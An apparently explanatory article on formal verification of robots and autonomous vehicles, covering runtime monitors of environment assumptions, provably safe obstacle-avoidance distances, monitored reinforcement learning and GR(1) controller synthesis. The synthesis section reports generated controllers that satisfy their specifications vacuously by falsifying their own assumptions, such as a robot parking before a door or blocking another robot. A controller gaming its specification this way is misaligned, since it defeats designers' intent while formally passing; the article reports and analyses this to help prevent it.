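The message includes the rejected event and the current expression, so a developer can work out which assumption failed. After the event is rejected, the proof does not apply to the car.

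The monitor takes about 0.5 milliseconds on average to process an event. A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 1.5 centimetres in that time, so the monitor itself causes no significant delay. The processing time did not grow over runs of up to 500 events, because the expression never gets longer. The monitor also added almost nothing to the memory used.

The original program would trigger the same report on this drive, although its proof covers drivers who accelerate in unsafe conditions. Because that program would not speed up, the report would be harmless in a car running it, though it is urgent in the other car. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a violation need not mean danger, and they leave distinguishing dangerous violations from acceptable ones to later work.

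### The Curiosity rover

The second experiment uses a simulation of NASA's Mars rover Curiosity. A decision program sends the rover round four waypoints, a to d, and moves its camera mast and its arm on the way. The program receives eight percepts, which report whether a movement is complete, whether the wheels, mast and arm are ready, and whether the mast and the arm are open or closed. Eight percepts allow 256 combinations. The property is

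□((B at_a ∧ B mast_open ∧ B arm_closed) ⇒ ◇(B at_b ∧ B mast_closed ∧ B arm_open)),

or in words: whenever the rover believes that it is patrolling waypoint a with its mast open and its arm closed, it will eventually believe that it is patrolling waypoint b with its mast closed and its arm open.

In the unstructured environment, the check ran out of memory on a computer with 16 gigabytes. Ferrando and colleagues then added nine rules. Three require the wheels, mast and arm to be ready before the rover completes a movement, and two state that neither the mast nor the arm can be open and closed at the same time. The other four state that every command to open or close the mast or the arm succeeds. With these rules, the checker confirmed the property after checking 10,438 states in 51 seconds.

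For the cruise control, the team could compare the results with and without assumptions. For the rover, they have only the result with assumptions, so this experiment doesn't show which rules the proof needs. The proof clearly relies heavily on the four rules about commands, which guarantee that the mast closes and the arm opens when the program commands it. Given these rules, the checker verifies that the program gives the right commands at the right waypoints.

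To test the monitor, the team made the simulated mast fail to open. The program gave the command, but the percept "mast open" never appeared. The monitor reported nothing until the program's next action, a turn to the right, because that was the first event the trace expression did not allow.

The monitor reached a verdict an average of 0.68 milliseconds after an event arrived, but the time from the failure to the report depends on when the program next acts. If the program had waited for the mast to open, the monitor would have reported nothing during the wait, because these trace expressions do not represent time. Ferrando and colleagues mention timed versions, which could in principle require "mast open" within, say, ten seconds of the command, but they do not use them here.

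### What a monitor of percepts misses

The monitor receives the same percepts as the program and has no other access to the road, so it can check whether the percepts are consistent with the assumptions but not whether they are true. If a dirty sensor or a wrong threshold in the discretiser produces "safe" when there is a lorry ahead, the driver can accelerate towards it without breaking the pedal rule. A monitor that compares the car's measured motion with physical equations could catch some of these errors.

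No monitor can report a violation of a liveness assumption, such as the drone inspection's assumption that the operator eventually starts the mission. The rules for the cruise control are easier to monitor because a driver who breaks the pedal rule does so at a definite moment.

This is also the best argument for monitoring assumptions instead of the property itself. The cruise control's property is a liveness property, so a monitor could never detect a violation of it. For the modified program, the pedal rule implies the property, and a monitor can detect a violation of the pedal rule immediately.

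### After the alarm

In the experiment, the monitor writes an error message, but the car still crashes. Ferrando and colleagues argued in 2018 that the response should depend on when the violation occurs. During testing, developers can revise the assumption, generate a new environment model, repeat the proof and test again. After deployment, the alarm should trigger a handover to a human or a failsafe system, or further reasoning about whether the car is still safe.

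The proposal to check the assumptions during testing is more convincing. If a test driver accelerates in unsafe conditions, the developers learn that the pedal rule is false, and once they drop it, the checker rejects the modified program. They must then change the program or accept a weaker property. However, the method can only find violations that occur in the tests, and test drivers may be more careful than the public.

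After deployment, this violation is hard to remedy. Handing control to a human does not help, because the driver is already in control and broke the assumption. A failsafe system that brakes would override the driver, which the team modified the program to avoid. The team would therefore face the same choice in designing the failsafe as it did between the two programs, and adding a monitor does not resolve it.

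There may also be too little time to stop. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 56 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the lorry is stationary and 40 metres ahead when the alarm comes, braking can make the collision less severe but can't prevent it, however fast the monitor is.

Recent work asks for more than an alarm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of what makes robots with learned components trustworthy, lists what engineers should specify for every condition they monitor:

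- the assumption;
- the signal used to check it, and how often it is updated;
- the rule for deciding that the assumption no longer holds;
- the required response and its deadline;
- who or what has the authority to confirm or resolve the event.

The cruise control study specifies the assumption, the signal and the rule, but not the response, deadline or authority. The survey also warns that detection is useless if the response comes too late to intervene safely, and that stopping immediately can itself be dangerous, such as when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. Monitors can also fail because their information is outdated, their thresholds are wrong, or they raise so many alerts that people stop reacting.

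Under the aviation standard ASTM F3269-21, a safety monitor watches a complex component, such as one based on machine learning, and switches to a simpler recovery function when the component behaves unsafely. In his doctoral thesis on drone monitors, *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Schirmer (2025) notes that the recovery has to suit the phase of flight, since a parachute that could save a cruising drone is dangerous during a landing approach. He built a tool that proves properties of monitor specifications, for example that a monitor never triggers braking and the parachute together. The tool found previously unknown critical errors in existing avionics specifications.

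Schirmer's simulations also showed that an aircraft can land outside the area meant to contain it even when the monitor works and the response starts. An unmanned gyrocopter, an aircraft held up by a freely turning rotor, must stay inside a virtual fence. When it crosses the fence, the monitor shuts off the engine and sets the controls to a fixed position, so the aircraft spirals slowly to the ground. A buffer of 1,200 metres beyond the fence is meant to contain the descent. In a strong breeze of 12.4 metres per second, some of the simulated flights came down outside the buffer because the wind disturbed the spiral and carried the aircraft further than the designers had expected. Two simulated fixed-wing aircraft that came down by parachute stayed within their 400-metre buffers in every run.

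The gyrocopter's failsafe thus depended on its own assumption about the wind, which the fence monitor did not check. Schirmer suggests either enlarging the buffer, which makes the monitor end the flight earlier, or prohibiting flights in such wind. He prefers the larger buffer where the airspace has room for it.

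## A ground robot among moving people and obstacles

The cruise control received "safe" as a percept, so its proof did not cover how much distance counts as safe. *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer, 2013) calculates such a distance for wheeled robots and proves that it is large enough. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) extends the proofs to robots with limited vision and inaccurate speed measurements, and also addresses whether a safe robot ever reaches its destination. The distance depends on the robot's brakes and reaction time, and on how fast the people around it can move, which the robot's designers don't control.

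### Decisions at intervals, motion in between

A robot can hit something between two decisions, so a model that jumps from one decision to the next could miss the collision. A hybrid model includes both the decisions and the motion between them. The software decides at an instant, for example, to brake, and then the robot's position and speed change continuously, according to differential equations, until the next decision.

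Mitsch and colleagues write their models as short programs in a notation called differential dynamic logic. The basic program is

(ctrl_obstacle ; ctrl_robot ; motion)*

First the obstacle picks a velocity, then the robot picks an action, and then both move for at most ε seconds. The star means that these steps repeat any number of times. On a straight line, the equations of motion are p′ = s, s′ = a and o′ = v, where the prime means "rate of change". Here p is the robot's position, s its speed and a its acceleration, while o is the obstacle's position and v its velocity. The full model also lets the robot drive along arcs.

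At every decision, the robot can brake as hard as possible. If it has already stopped, it can also stay where it is, and if every obstacle is far enough away, it can choose a new curve and accelerate. Each obstacle can move in any direction at any speed up to a limit V, and can change both instantly. No real person can do that, but allowing it makes the model an over-approximation that includes every way a person can move at speeds up to V.

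| Symbol | Meaning | Describes |
|---|---|---|
| b | braking power | robot |
| A | maximum acceleration | robot |
| ε | longest time between two decisions, including sensor and motor delays | robot |
| V | top speed of any obstacle | environment |

The braking power b also depends on the floor. Mitsch and colleagues suggest setting b to either the minimum braking power specified for the brakes or the braking power the robot can achieve on the current terrain. The second choice is partly an assumption about the environment.

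The proofs use symbols instead of numbers, so they cover every value of V. Engineers make their assumption about the world when they replace V with a number.

### What counts as safe

A robot cannot stop people from walking into it while it is parked, so proving that nobody ever touches it would require strict assumptions about everybody else. Mitsch and colleagues instead prove several weaker properties, which differ in how much they require of the robot and of others.

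| Property | What the robot guarantees | What it assumes of others |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never touches an obstacle. | Obstacles never move. |
| Passive safety | It touches nothing while it is moving. | They move no faster than V. |
| Passive friendly safety | It also stops far enough away for others to stop in time. | They move no faster than V, react within a time τ and can brake with at least a power b_o. |

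Passive safety permits a robot to dart in front of a cyclist and stop just before the impact, because the robot is stationary when the cyclist hits it. Passive friendly safety rules this out by adding the cyclist's stopping distance, V²/(2b_o) + τV, to the distance the robot must keep. For a person who walks at V = 1.6 m/s, reacts within τ = 0.5 s and slows down at b_o = 2 m/s², this adds 1.44 metres.

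The proof of passive friendly safety has two parts. The first shows that when the robot stops, it always leaves the obstacle enough room to stop too. The second shows that this room gives the obstacle at least one way to stop without a collision. The proof does not show that the obstacle will stop, so a person looking at a phone may have enough room and still walk into the robot.

Mitsch and colleagues also define passive orientation safety, for robots whose sensors do not cover every direction. Such a robot is responsible only for obstacles that were visible when it chose its curve, and it must always be able to stop within the area it could see then. Obstacles outside that area must keep out of its way until they become visible. This definition suits roads with lanes better than a hall full of pedestrians.

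### The minimum distance

For passive safety, the theorem states that if the robot starts at rest, and not in contact with anything, then every run of the program satisfies

s ≠ 0 → ‖p − o‖ > 0,

or in words: whenever the robot is moving, the distance between it and the obstacle is greater than zero. There are infinitely many runs, so the proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every pass through the program preserves. The invariant here is

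s ≠ 0 → ‖p − o‖ > s²/2b + V·s/b.

The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far the obstacle can travel in the s/b seconds the robot takes to brake.

Suppose the robot brakes for t seconds while the obstacle approaches head-on at speed V. The gap shrinks by st − bt²/2 + Vt. The right-hand side of the invariant shrinks by the same amount because the robot is now slower, so the invariant still holds.

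Accelerating is more demanding, because the gap shrinks while the distance needed for stopping grows. The robot may therefore accelerate only if the invariant would still hold after ε seconds at full acceleration. Working backwards from this condition gives the minimum distance:

‖p − o‖ > s²/2b + V·s/b + (A/b + 1)·(Aε²/2 + ε(s + V)).

The last bracket is the distance the robot and the obstacle cover together before the robot can decide again. The 1 in front of it adds that distance to the total, and the A/b adds the extra distance covered during the braking that follows, which takes longer because the robot will be faster by then.

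A straight line is the worst case, but the theorem must also hold for every arc the robot could choose. Mitsch and colleagues proved it with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid models. They supplied the invariants and a few hints, 12 lines in all, and the prover completed a proof of 51,956 steps in about four and a half minutes.

The proofs also corrected the dynamic window algorithm, an established method published in 1997 that the robot uses to make decisions. The algorithm rules out speeds from which the robot could not stop before the nearest obstacle, but its original condition included only the braking distance, not the reaction time. If a robot moves at 1 m/s, brakes and accelerates at 1 m/s² and decides every 0.05 seconds, its braking distance is 50 centimetres, but it needs 60 to stop.

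### One robot and three values of V

The right-hand column shows how much V matters for the same robot. It gives the highest speed at which the robot may still accelerate when an obstacle is 1.25 metres away.

| V | Who or what is moving | Minimum distance at 1 m/s | Highest speed at 1.25 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | nothing | 0.60 m | 1.48 m/s |
| 1.6 m/s | a person walking | 2.36 m | 0.55 m/s |
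| 3 m/s | a person running | 3.90 m | 0.29 m/s |

After the robot decides to accelerate, it takes 0.05 seconds to reach its next decision and 1.05 seconds to brake to a halt, or 1.1 seconds in total. Raising V by 1 metre per second therefore adds 1.1 metres to the distance. The robot, its software and the theorem are the same in all three rows, and the proof does not establish which row is right for a given building.

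The 2017 article's table of minimum distances for moving obstacles mistakenly repeats the figures for stationary ones, which leave out V. With V at 1 m/s, the table lists 0.61 metres for this robot, but the formula gives 1.70 metres. A robot that used the listed distance would be safe only among stationary obstacles.

To simplify the arithmetic, Mitsch and colleagues measure distance along the two axes of the floor plan and use the larger value. This errs on the safe side, because if a walking person is diagonally ahead, the robot may have to stay as far as 3.34 metres away instead of 2.36.

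### The walking speed in factory standards

Safety engineers in factories make the same kind of assumption. The international standard ISO 13855 concerns devices such as light curtains, which stop a machine when somebody approaches, and how far from the danger to install them. In its 2010 edition, the general formula is

S = K·T + C,

where S is the minimum distance, K the speed at which a person approaches, T the time from detection until the machine has stopped, and C an allowance for how far a hand or arm can reach past the device before it reacts. For a person who walks towards the machine, the standard sets K at 1.6 m/s. ISO published a revised edition in 2024.

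ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, applies this reasoning to robots that share a space with people. In a mode called speed and separation monitoring, the robot must keep a minimum distance from everyone nearby, slowing or stopping when necessary. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 that ISO incorporated into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, explains how to calculate that distance. The calculation adds up how far the person walks before the robot stops, how far the robot moves before it begins to brake, its braking distance, the reaching allowance and the errors in the measured positions. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, designers must assume that the person is moving straight towards the robot at 1.6 m/s.

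This is nearly the passive safety formula, with K in place of V. The main difference is that Mitsch and colleagues also allow for a robot that speeds up before it brakes.

People sometimes run in factories. Suppose a machine takes half a second to stop and its light curtain is 0.8 metres away, which is K·T without the reaching allowance. Somebody running at 3 m/s covers this distance in 0.27 seconds, so they reach the machine 0.23 seconds before it stops.

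The ground robot can also hit a person who moves faster than V, the maximum obstacle speed assumed in its model. Suppose its engineers set V at 1.6 m/s, and it has just decided to accelerate because the nearest person is slightly more than 2.36 metres away. That person is running towards it at 3 m/s. The robot brakes at its next decision, 0.05 seconds later, but the two collide after 0.62 seconds, when the robot is still moving at almost half a metre per second. The theorem remains true because it covers only obstacles that move no faster than V.

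A higher V would protect the runner. Setting it at 10 m/s would cover nearly everyone, but the robot would then need 11.6 metres of free space to accelerate at walking pace, and few corridors have that much. Setting it at 1.6 m/s is a compromise between safety and usefulness, and the proof cannot show whether it is a good one.

Mitsch and colleagues offer two ways to make the compromise less severe. The robot may use a lower V whenever it knows that only slow obstacles are nearby, and in one version of the model each obstacle has its own top speed. Both require the robot to recognize what is nearby. If its software mistakes a child for a trolley and assigns the child a trolley's top speed, the robot will keep too short a distance.

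### Inaccurate sensors and slippery floors

The basic model assumes that the robot measures its position and speed exactly and that its brakes do precisely what the software commands. Mitsch and colleagues drop these assumptions one at a time. In each case, they let the error take any value within fixed limits and prove passive safety again with a larger distance from obstacles.

- Position: the measured position can differ from the true one by up to Δp. The robot adds Δp to the minimum distance.
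- Speed: the measured speed can be wrong by up to Δs. The robot calculates as if it were moving at the measured speed plus Δs.
- Motors and brakes: the robot may get only a fraction of the acceleration or braking it commands, but never less than Δa, a number between 0 and 1. The robot replaces b with b·Δa.

In the last case, a robot accelerates on a dry floor and then has to brake on a wet one. These are the distances for the robot in the earlier example, with V at 1.6 m/s:

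| Source of error | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| none | 2.36 m |
| position wrong by up to 10 cm | 2.46 m |
| speed wrong by up to 0.1 m/s | 2.64 m |
| brakes may deliver only half their power | 4.59 m |

Poor brakes cost far more than poor measurements because the person keeps walking during the whole of the longer stop.

The limits are also assumptions about the environment. Engineers have to find values for them, perhaps from a data sheet or from measurements. If an error has no firm upper limit, they can choose one that it rarely exceeds, such as the range of two standard deviations that Mitsch and colleagues suggest as an example. The safety guarantee then holds only with some probability.

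Adding 10 centimetres to the distance from every detected obstacle does not help with an obstacle that the sensors miss altogether, such as a glass door, which a laser scanner may not detect. Passive orientation safety would class the door as invisible, so the robot could drive into it without violating the theorem.

### Whether the robot gets anywhere

A robot that never moves is passively safe. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also prove liveness properties, and these need different assumptions about other people.

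In one model, a robot and an obstacle approach an intersection on different roads. The robot passes first if that is safe, and otherwise waits for the obstacle to pass. An obstacle that stopped in the intersection would block it forever, so the model requires the obstacle to always move at a minimum speed, V_min, or faster. Under this assumption, the robot can always cross without a collision.

Guaranteeing safety requires a limit on how fast others can move, while guaranteeing progress requires them to keep moving at some minimum speed, V_min. If the obstacle is 4 metres from the intersection and V_min is 0.5 m/s, the robot may have to wait 8 seconds before it can set off. If V_min is 0.1 m/s, it may have to wait 40 seconds. A person who stops in a doorway to talk violates the minimum-speed assumption, so the robot remains safe but is no longer guaranteed to reach its destination.

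### Comparing the motion with the model

Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method checks whether a running robot behaves as the model used in its safety proof allows. It automatically generates monitors from the model, along with a proof that they are correct. These monitors compare measured positions and speeds with the equations of motion, whereas the cruise control's monitor received only percepts.

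A controller monitor checks whether each action the robot's software proposes is one the model allows. The model always allows braking, but it allows acceleration only if the nearest obstacle is further away than the minimum distance. The software can be of any kind and needs no proof of its own.

A model monitor also checks the outcome by testing whether any run of the model leads from one measurement to the next. Suppose the robot was moving at 1 m/s and commanded an acceleration of 1 m/s² for 0.05 seconds. According to the equations, it should now be moving at 1.05 m/s and have travelled 5.1 centimetres. If it is still moving at 1 m/s, perhaps because its wheels are slipping, no run of the basic model leads to that measurement. The monitor then triggers a failsafe action, such as stopping the robot or cutting its power.

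Real measurements never match an equation exactly, so a monitor that required equality would constantly raise alarms. The models with error limits help here too, because they specify how much deviation the proof allows.

Mitsch and colleagues write that the monitors trigger the failsafe early enough for the robot to stop in time. This is convincing for bad decisions, which a monitor can reject before they take effect. It is less convincing for the assumption that obstacles move no faster than V. By the time a monitor detects a runner exceeding V, it may be too late for braking to prevent a collision, as with the cruise control.

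### A robot that learns within proved limits

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns which actions pay. It normally has to make mistakes to learn from them, which is unacceptable if a mistake is a collision. In 2018, Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, used ModelPlex monitors to restrict what such a program may try. At every step, their algorithm does the following:

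1. The model monitor checks whether the last movement fits the proved model.
2. If it does, the program may choose only among actions that the controller monitor accepts.
3. If it does not, the program may choose any action at all.

If the model describes the environment accurately, the program provably never reaches an unsafe state, even while it is still learning. The proof holds for any learning method because the monitors remove dangerous options before the program chooses.

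They tested this in a simple simulation of a car that follows another, and in which the program could accelerate, brake or hold its speed relative to the car in front. After training, they started the car from each of 12,848 situations in which a crash was avoidable. The results after 100,000 training steps were:

| Training | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
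| Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The monitors eliminated crashes, as expected from the theorem. The program also learned to follow steadily from more starting situations, which Fulton and Platzer take as a sign that the restrictions make learning more efficient. But even with monitors, the car lost contact with the one in front in 96 per cent of the starting situations. The guarantee doesn't prevent this because it covers only collisions.

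In a second test, the simulation departed from the model by suddenly moving the two cars two units closer together, with a probability of 5 per cent, which the equations do not allow. The program trained with monitors for 100,000 steps now crashed from 5 starting situations, compared with 10,561 for the one trained without them. So the restrictions remained useful when the model was slightly wrong, although the theorem no longer applied.

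The third step of the algorithm is the most debatable. Fulton and Platzer argue that once the model has failed, there is no reason to trust its list of safe actions, so the program may try others. But a model that is wrong in one respect can still be useful for choosing safe actions. If somebody runs towards a robot whose model assumes walking speed, the model has failed but braking is still sensible, and the algorithm as written would also let the robot accelerate.

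A variant of the algorithm addresses part of this problem by rewarding the program, once the model has failed, for returning to situations that the model describes. When the sudden shifts had a 50 per cent probability, the variant crashed from 34 starting situations and the original from 41. At 5 per cent, the variant crashed from 2 and the original from 3. Fulton and Platzer call their experiments preliminary, and differences this small could be due to chance.

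Their later paper, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), deals with environments where a single model can't be relied on. Engineers prepare several models in advance, each with its own proof. The robot takes only actions that are safe according to every remaining model, and it discards any model that its observations contradict. The guarantee still assumes that at least one of the models is correct, but this is weaker than assuming that one particular model is correct.

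This works best when the models make different predictions. Suppose one model limits people to 1.6 m/s and another to 3 m/s. Seeing a single runner would refute the first model, but seeing people walk can never refute the second, because walkers also stay below 3 m/s. The robot would have to keep the longer distance of 3.90 metres indefinitely, unless its engineers had another reason to rule out runners.

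### A new model for every obstacle

A robot can build a model from its current sensor readings instead of using one prepared in advance. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) describes a small wheeled robot that does this with a Raspberry Pi computer and a laser scanner that produces about five scans per second.

The robot drives straight ahead until the scanner detects something in its path. It then builds a small model of its immediate surroundings, in which it can drive straight or turn 90 degrees left or right. The model is a tree of short sequences of these moves, so the model checker can search it quickly. The checker tests the claim that no sequence leads safely past the obstacle. A counterexample is a sequence that gets past it safely, and the robot uses that sequence as its plan.

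To decide whether a left turn would be safe, for example, the robot calculates where the detected points would be once it has driven up to the obstacle. It then checks a rectangle to its left, slightly larger than the strip it would drive through. If the rectangle contains no points, the robot can turn left and continue. Otherwise, it considers the right side and then longer sequences.

Chandler and colleagues wrote a new model checker for speed. In earlier work with a simulated car, the standard tool SPIN checked the model in about 20 milliseconds, but compiling the model and passing messages back and forth took about 3 seconds, long enough for a person to walk almost 5 metres. The new checker is minimal and built into the robot's own program, so there is nothing to compile. In tests with a cul-de-sac and a free-standing obstacle, the robot performed significantly better than one that plans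 only a single step ahead.

A model like this has no map that could become outdated, but it depends on three assumptions: the surroundings are static, the robot carries out its movements with tolerable accuracy, and the scanner's errors stay within limits. The first amounts to setting V to 0, and the other two resemble the error limits of Mitsch and colleagues.

The scan shows where a person is standing but not where they will be when the robot turns. A person walking at 1.6 m/s moves 32 centimetres between scans and can step into the rectangle after the robot has found it empty. While the robot drives straight ahead, it keeps checking the area in front of it and replans if something appears there. This will often prevent a collision, but Chandler and colleagues do not include moving obstacles in their model, so the plan is not guaranteed to avoid people who are walking.

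## Robots whose controllers are generated from assumptions

People wrote the decision programs for the search robot, the drone and the cruise control, then checked them with a model checker. In reactive synthesis, people write only the assumptions and the requirements. A tool then computes a controller that meets the requirements in every environment that satisfies the assumptions, or reports that no such controller exists. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers developed the technique for programs that continuously receive inputs and respond to them, and later adapted it to robots.

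A programmer can often guess what a badly worded assumption was supposed to mean, but a synthesis tool works only from the formula, so a mistake in the assumptions carries over into the robot's behaviour.

The tool treats the task as a game in which, at each step, the environment makes a move, such as opening a door, and the robot responds. If the robot has a strategy that wins against every environment the assumptions allow, the specification is called realizable, and the tool outputs the strategy as a finite state machine.

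The computing time for arbitrary LTL formulas is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, according to *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016). Many roboticists therefore use a restricted form called GR(1) (Generalized Reactivity of rank 1), for which the time grows only with the square of the size of the game. GR(1) still covers most of the common patterns of LTL requirements, according to *Spectra* (2019).

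### A robot and a door

A GR(1) specification has three parts for the environment and three for the robot:

(initₑ ∧ □stepₑ ∧ □◇goalₑ) ⇒ (initᵣ ∧ □stepᵣ ∧ □◇goalᵣ).

The initial conditions describe the first moment, the step rules limit what may happen from one moment to the next, and the goals must come true again and again. Each side can have several step rules and several goals.

Suppose a robot has to get through a door into the next room. The door opens towards the robot, so it can't open while the robot is standing right in front of it. The robot can be at a waiting spot to one side, in front of the door, or in the next room. It drives from the waiting spot into the next room in one step.

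| Part | Assumed of the door | Required of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | It is closed. | It is at the waiting spot. |
| Step rule | If the robot is in front of it, it is closed at the next moment: □(in_front ⇒ ○¬open). | It enters the next room only when the door is open: □((¬next_room ∧ ○next_room) ⇒ ○open). |
| Goal | It is open again and again: □◇open. | It is in the next room again and again: □◇next_room. |

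The environment moves first at each step, so its step rules can refer to the robot's current position but not its next one. The robot sees the door's new state before moving. A sensible controller waits to one side until the door opens, drives through, and stays in the next room, which satisfies □◇next_room.

### When no controller exists

If the engineer leaves out the assumption □◇open, the door may stay closed forever. No controller can then guarantee that the robot gets through, so the tool reports that the specification is unrealizable. It can also compute a counterstrategy, a way for the environment to defeat every controller. Here the counterstrategy is to keep the door closed.

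Software can even suggest the missing assumption. The method in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) starts by assuming that the environment is fair in all its moves, which means it makes each move infinitely often if it has infinitely many chances to. The method then drops these fairness assumptions one at a time until it can't drop any more without ruling out a controller.

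For the door, the algorithm would generate the assumption that the door does not stay closed forever while the robot waits. This makes the task solvable, but the algorithm has no information about whether somebody locks the door at night. Engineers who accept the assumption without checking it run the same risk as those who exclude an inconvenient counterexample from the drone's model.

### When the robot makes its own assumption false

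With □◇open included, the tool can find a controller, but it may not be the one the engineer wanted. The robot can drive to the front of the door at its first step and stay there. The door is then closed from the next moment on, so the assumption that it opens again and again is false. This makes the whole formula true, so the robot satisfies its specification without ever reaching the next room.

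In this case the guarantee holds vacuously because the robot itself has made the assumption false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises to win if none of his players gets injured. He can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring one of his own players shortly before the end of the game.

Real tools produce such controllers. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a maze of six cells, in two rows of three, where robots can change rows only in the middle column. One robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. A second must keep visiting the lower left and upper right corners, and the first robot's specification assumes that the second does so.

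Although the two robots could take turns in the middle passage, the synthesis tool slugs generated a controller that makes its robot let the other one go up, then move into the lower left corner and stay there for ever. The assumption about the other robot then fails, because that robot can never visit the corner again. If the other robot does not set off immediately, the controlled robot parks in the middle passage instead.

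GR(1) tools such as slugs offer partial protection because they require the robot to obey its step rules for as long as the environment obeys its own, even if a recurring assumption fails. The robot in front of the door therefore never tries to drive through it while it is closed, but it no longer has to reach its goal. In this example the failed assumption affects progress and not safety, although a lack of progress could itself be dangerous if somebody needed the door as a fire exit.

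A better assumption is □◇(open ∨ in_front), which means that, again and again, the door is open or the robot is in front of it. A robot that parks in front of the door now makes the assumption true, so it still has to reach the next room. A robot that waits to one side can rely on the door opening. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) argues that an assumption is meaningful only if the environment has some strategy for fulfilling it whatever the agent does. The new assumption passes this test, but the original □◇open fails it because the door cannot open if the robot never moves away from it.

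### Four goals for a controller

Bloem and colleagues trace the problem to how synthesis scores outcomes. It forbids only the case in which the assumptions hold and the requirements fail, and treats the other three combinations as equally good. A robot that fails its requirements after an assumption stops holding therefore scores as well as one that meets them. Bloem and colleagues propose four goals for a controller, but standard synthesis guarantees only the first.

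| Goal | At the door |
|---|---|
| "Be Correct!" | If the assumptions hold, get through the door. |
| "Don't be Lazy!" | Get through even if the door was already open at the start, contrary to the assumption. |
| "Never Give Up!" | Keep trying even if nobody can promise that the door will open. |
| "Cooperate!" | Do not stop the door from opening. |

A controller that does only what its specification requires can be dangerous. According to *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013), no restrictions on the controller apply once the environment violates its assumptions. Bloem and colleagues imagine an air traffic system that assumes fewer than 100 planes will arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the controller could stop serving planes altogether without violating its specification, even though it might have been able to serve them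 all by responding a little more slowly.

One remedy is to weaken the step assumptions as far as possible before generating the controller. Another is to require the controller to tolerate up to k violations at a time, provided that the periods without violations are long enough for recovery. Robust synthesis looks for a controller whose failures stay in proportion to the environment's, measured, for example, by the number of steps at which a rule is broken. All of these methods still design the controller for the worst environment, so it may do less than it could in an easier one.

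Bloem and colleagues discuss best-effort strategies for robots that cannot be certain of success. This approach rules out a strategy if another succeeds in every environment where the first does and in at least one more. By this standard, waiting beside an unreliable door is better than driving away, because the door might open. Some other methods model the environment as random and maximize the probability of success, while others warn a human operator some steps before the controller might fail.

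Cooperation requires information about the other party. Assume-guarantee synthesis computes controllers for two parties together, and each controller works with any partner that meets the partner's own specification. Rational synthesis assumes that the other parties pursue known goals and have no reason to deviate from the strategies it suggests to them. Two robots from the same company can meet these conditions more easily than a robot and a crowd of visitors.

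Bloem and colleagues conclude that no existing method achieves all four goals. Majumdar and colleagues later made progress on cooperation with an algorithm that allows only controllers that leave the environment, at every point, some way of fulfilling its recurring goals. In the maze, the algorithm produces the controller in which the robots take turns. Its worst-case computing time grows no faster than that of ordinary GR(1) synthesis. *Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots* (2023) uses a version of slugs that similarly prevents the robot from blocking the environment's goals.

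### Checking a generated controller before it runs

Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, use an established test to find assumptions that a robot can make false. They remove the robot's initial conditions and step rules and replace its goal with one that can never be met, so the robot can win only by making an assumption false. If it can win from any situation the game can reach, the specification has a loophole, and the tool can list the assumptions responsible.

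They also audit the finished controller for situations from which it can no longer reach the designer's goal. They generated controllers for a coffee machine, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated robot that fetches groceries, and a drone that flies through gates. Some specifications were realizable but produced controllers that could enter a loop with no way to the goal. They tried two ways of describing what happens when a robot retries a failed action, and one of them led to such loops. The auditor blocks controllers with these loops before they reach the robot.

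In these systems, the environment consists of reports from the robot's own components, such as "trajectory completed" or "trajectory failed". During test flights, the drone sometimes lost track of its position, and its controller followed the failure branch that the auditor had checked. Conner and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers the controller's response to a report, but not whether the report is correct. The same limit applies to the cruise control's percepts.

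### Repairing a controller after a violation

Even a well-phrased assumption can prove false while the robot is working, and the simplest response is to stop. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Arnsberger and colleagues, 2016) describes a delivery robot designed to put itself in a passively safe state when a monitor finds that an obstacle is faster than assumed. But a robot that stops whenever an assumption fails will leave many tasks unfinished.

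*INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tries to repair the controller so that the robot can continue. In one example, a robot carries a cup between a loading table and an assembly table in a factory. Its specification assumes that the cup becomes full or empty only while it is on a table, and forbids the robot from bringing an empty cup into the assembly area. If the cup suddenly becomes empty halfway to the assembly table, the robot is not allowed to go on, and it has no skill for turning back from where it is.

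INPROVF represents the violation as three items: the situation before, the skill the robot was using, and the situation after. It then does the following:

1. A language model describes the workspace and the existing controller in ordinary English. It does this once per workspace, in advance.
2. Given these descriptions, the task and the violation, the language model proposes new skills. Each has a starting condition and a result, and may have stages in between. For the cup, a suitable skill drives the robot back to the loading area.
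3. A program checks the format, adds the skills to the specification, and relaxes the broken assumption so that it permits what has just happened. The tool slugs then tests whether the new specification is realizable.
4. If it is not, software analyses the counterstrategy and tells the language model which rule a skill breaks or which goal remains out of reach. The language model tries again, up to five times.

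In the factory workspace, for example, the language model once generated a skill that would have driven the robot into an area containing a traffic cone, and the check rejected it. The guarantee therefore does not depend on the language model being reliable, because a bad skill only causes a delay.

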